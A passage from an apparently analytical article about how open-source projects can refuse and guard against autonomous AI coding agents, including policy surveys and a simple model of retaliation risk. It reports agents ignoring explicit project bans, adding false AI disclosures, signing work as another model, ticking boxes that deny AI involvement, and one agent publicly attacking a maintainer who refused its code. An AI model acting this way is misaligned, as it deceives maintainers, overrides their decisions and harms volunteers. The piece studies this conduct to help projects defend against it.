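One message raised disclosure rates to 55–97% and verification rates to 90–100%, counting the runs that were already compliant. Some agents added false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and in some runs an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved.

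Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. They suggest this is because developers reward coding agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping. Quoting the ban in advance barely improved compliance. Three of the agents ignored it every time, and GPT-5.5 obeyed it in 3 of 30 runs.

The agents may also have been siding with the person who told them to fix the problem, since the ban came from somebody else's project. A maintainer might have even less influence than the feedback message did, because that message came from the agent's own software. Developers have good reason to make agents wary of instructions from strangers, which attackers can use to take control of an agent.

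The experiment used copies of the projects, so no maintainer refused anything and no agent had a chance to retaliate. Newer models may also behave differently. But the results are direct evidence that an agent can receive a clear, correct explanation of a ban and continue anyway.

### What this means for a long, conciliatory refusal

A maintainer who over-explains a refusal tends to mention things the agent could improve. Suppose an agent submits a solution to a task that the project reserves for human newcomers. The maintainer, hoping to sound fair, writes that the idea is promising but that the tests are thin and the description doesn't mention AI. These are requests to extend the work, which the agents in the experiment were good at following. The agent may well add tests and a disclosure and resubmit, and the maintainer then has to refuse it again without being able to cite either problem.

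The maintainer would do better to give only the deciding reason, that the task is for people. If the project would accept an improved version, it is worth adding one sentence that names the missing step, because an agent will often supply it after a single message.

The experiment also gives less reason to expect a long explanation to teach future agents to stay away, which was the main purpose of Shambaugh's reply to the matplotlib agent. An agent would have to find the explanation and then act on it, and the tested agents seldom opened even a project's own rules. Training on such threads could conceivably influence later models, but the experiment didn't test that.

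Yang and colleagues didn't vary the length or tone of the feedback, so they can't show that a long refusal works worse than a short one. They do show that a project can't rely on agents to enforce a ban on themselves. They recommend controls that the agent can't override. For example, a project could automatically close agents' pull requests, or accept no code until a person has reviewed it.

### What projects do now

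Most projects with an AI policy allow AI contributions. In September 2026, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli's *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* classified 281 policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. It found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026.

Permission usually comes with conditions, and 67.3% of the policies require substantial human involvement. Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work. The most common were closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning users (39) and disallowing autonomous agents (26). The database project rqlite warns that it may close such work "without comment". The testing tool Vitest labels suspicious submissions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

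More than a quarter of the policies also forbid AI in comments and discussions, and the database project DuckDB says it may hide comments that seem to come from AI. These rules save maintainers from debating an agent in the project's own threads, although the agent can continue the argument on its own blog.

Under the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, autonomous agents must stop and update their memory to exclude the project from their targets. An agent that obeyed would remember the refusal in later sessions, but given Yang and colleagues' results, it would be unwise to count on that.

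Matplotlib has one of the firmest policies. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the rules of six open-source projects and organisations and gave only matplotlib full marks for enforcement. Its policy prohibits autonomous agents and provides for banning their accounts and reporting them to GitHub. A report could hurt an operator more than a ban from one project, because GitHub can remove the account from every project at once. But the score rates the written policy, not how often anyone enforces it. Shambaugh held off banning the agent that attacked him.

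The same agent also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy assumed that a human was behind every contribution. A participant on SymPy's mailing list objected that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment, but the pull request was closed without being merged, and the related issue was still open in May 2026. Manita and Amari therefore have a stake in showing that SymPy's policy falls short, though the gap they describe is real.

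Many maintainers reject agents' pull requests without giving a reason. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 219 security-related pull requests by AI agents that projects had closed without merging. Nobody gave a reason for 38.8% of them, and another 12.3% were closed after a period of inactivity, often automatically. Earlier research on agents' pull requests in general found that nearly two-thirds of rejections came without an explanation.

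This is the opposite of over-explaining, and it suggests that long, anxious refusals were unusual. But the data end in August 2025, six months before the matplotlib attack, so they can't show whether maintainers have become more careful since. Some of the silence could also be appeasement.

### Safeguards that make retaliation less likely

The measures in these policies mostly deal with bad or excessive submissions. To protect a reviewer, a safeguard has to lower the probability of retaliation (q), the harm retaliation would do (L), or both.

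Making operators identifiable should lower q, the expected chance of retaliation, and it gives a maintainer someone to complain to. The invented reviewer from the previous section expected a 10% chance of retaliation and a loss of 30 if it happened, and would refuse only submissions with more than a 42% chance of being bad. If identification cut q to 2%, that threshold would fall to 22%, close to the 17% for a reviewer with no fear.

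Publicly naming operators can harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as contributors whose employer or government might punish them. A platform could reduce this harm by checking operators' identities privately and revealing them only after a serious complaint. Requiring agents to name their own operators would be less reliable, since agents that misstate which company built them could also misstate who runs them.

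Legal liability would give an identified operator another reason to supervise an agent. It could also lower L if the target received compensation, though a lawsuit takes time and money that a volunteer may not have. Manita and Amari point out that an agent has no legal standing to make promises about its code and can't insure itself against harm, and that the European Union's AI Act can't settle who is responsible when the agent itself is the deployer. In the matplotlib case, somebody did set the agent running, but nobody knew who, so liability depends on identifying the operator. Liability might also discourage careful people from running useful agents if it covered behaviour they had taken reasonable steps to prevent.

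In Hora and colleagues' sample, 43.4% of policies make the human contributor accountable. Such a rule can justify a ban, but it does little to deter an operator the project can't find.

Bans reduce the number of times a maintainer has to refuse the same account. Their effect on q is less certain, because a ban can provoke a human operator, as it can a Reddit user, and the operator can open a new account. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, go further and keep a public list of people who submit bad AI work. The list warns other projects, but it also gives the people on it a grievance, and one mistake can hurt a newcomer's standing across projects. A private report to the platform seems less likely to provoke reprisals.

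### Safeguards that reduce the harm

When a refusal comes from a shared account, an agent has no individual to name, which should lower L, the reviewer's possible loss. If L fell from 30 to 10 for the invented reviewer, the threshold would fall from 42% to 25%. Anonymity may also make reviewers more candid, as hidden ratings did on Airbnb. The protection is only partial, because an agent could still look up a project's maintainers and pick one to name.

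Shared accounts make it harder for outsiders to spot a biased or careless reviewer. A project can limit this by recording privately who made each decision and letting a different maintainer hear appeals. A refusal from a shared account might also discourage newcomers. On Reddit, however, withdrawal was only 1.3 percentage points higher after a team notice than after one from a moderator's personal account, so switching from a named moderator to a team may discourage few additional people.

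Handing a refusal to a colleague lowers L only if the colleague has less to lose. A paid employee with a supportive company may have less to lose than a volunteer who is being stalked. But if the same tough person signs every difficult refusal, that person will receive most of the attacks.

Automatic closure removes the human decision and most of the reason to blame anyone in particular, but it can also shut out people. Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests, 100 of them from autonomous agents, and a detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It closes 90 pull requests from agents and 45 from people, so a third of the closures are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the share of mistakes is highest where agents are a small minority. Vitest's three-day wait gives a wrongly flagged person an easy way to object, but it also gives an agent the chance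 to claim to be human.

Locking a thread limits the time a maintainer can lose to an argument. It doesn't stop an agent from posting elsewhere, and it silences people who wanted to defend the maintainer or correct a mistake.

Supporting targets lowers L without changing what happens to anyone's code. A project could agree in advance that colleagues will read the hostile post, answer questions about it and publish a short factual statement. If an attack takes 40 hours to deal with and colleagues take on 30 of them, the target has 10 hours of work instead of 40, though the project's total hours stay the same. A public statement may draw readers to an attack that few had noticed, so it makes sense to publish one only after the attack has spread.

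Retaliation is probably rare, so it alone gives most projects little reason to adopt burdensome safeguards. A written rule, a standard refusal and an agreement to support anyone who gets attacked take very little effort. Automatically closing submissions or blocking new contributors would need a stronger justification, such as more submissions than the maintainers can read.

### The case for explaining refusals courteously to everyone

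Maintainers still have good reason to give every contributor a polite explanation, because they often can't tell whether an agent is behind the account. Silence leaves a human beginner as confused as the Reddit users who never learned why their posts were removed. Other contributors can read the explanation too. Even if the account does belong to an agent, the explanation may reach an operator who didn't know the rule and can change the agent's instructions.

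Treating everyone with the same courtesy isn't appeasement, and it makes appeasement easier to notice. If refusals are usually two sentences long and one agent gets four paragraphs, a colleague can ask why.

The main objection to explaining refusals is the work it creates for the maintainer. An agent can submit code faster than a person can explain refusals, and some people treat any reason as an invitation to argue. Standard messages answer most of this objection. In Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert's research, bots' explanations did about as well as human ones, so a maintainer can choose a reason from a list and let software post it. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that even a one-word tag such as "risk", "test" or "design" would help.

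A moderator who has given a reason can also stop replying, without being discourteous, when the other person becomes abusive. A maintainer can do the same with an agent that keeps arguing.

A standard refusal for the task reserved for newcomers might read: "Thank you, but this issue is for human contributors under our policy. I'm closing this and won't accept a revised version." With a link to the policy, this lets a person see what went wrong without giving an agent a list of improvements to work through.
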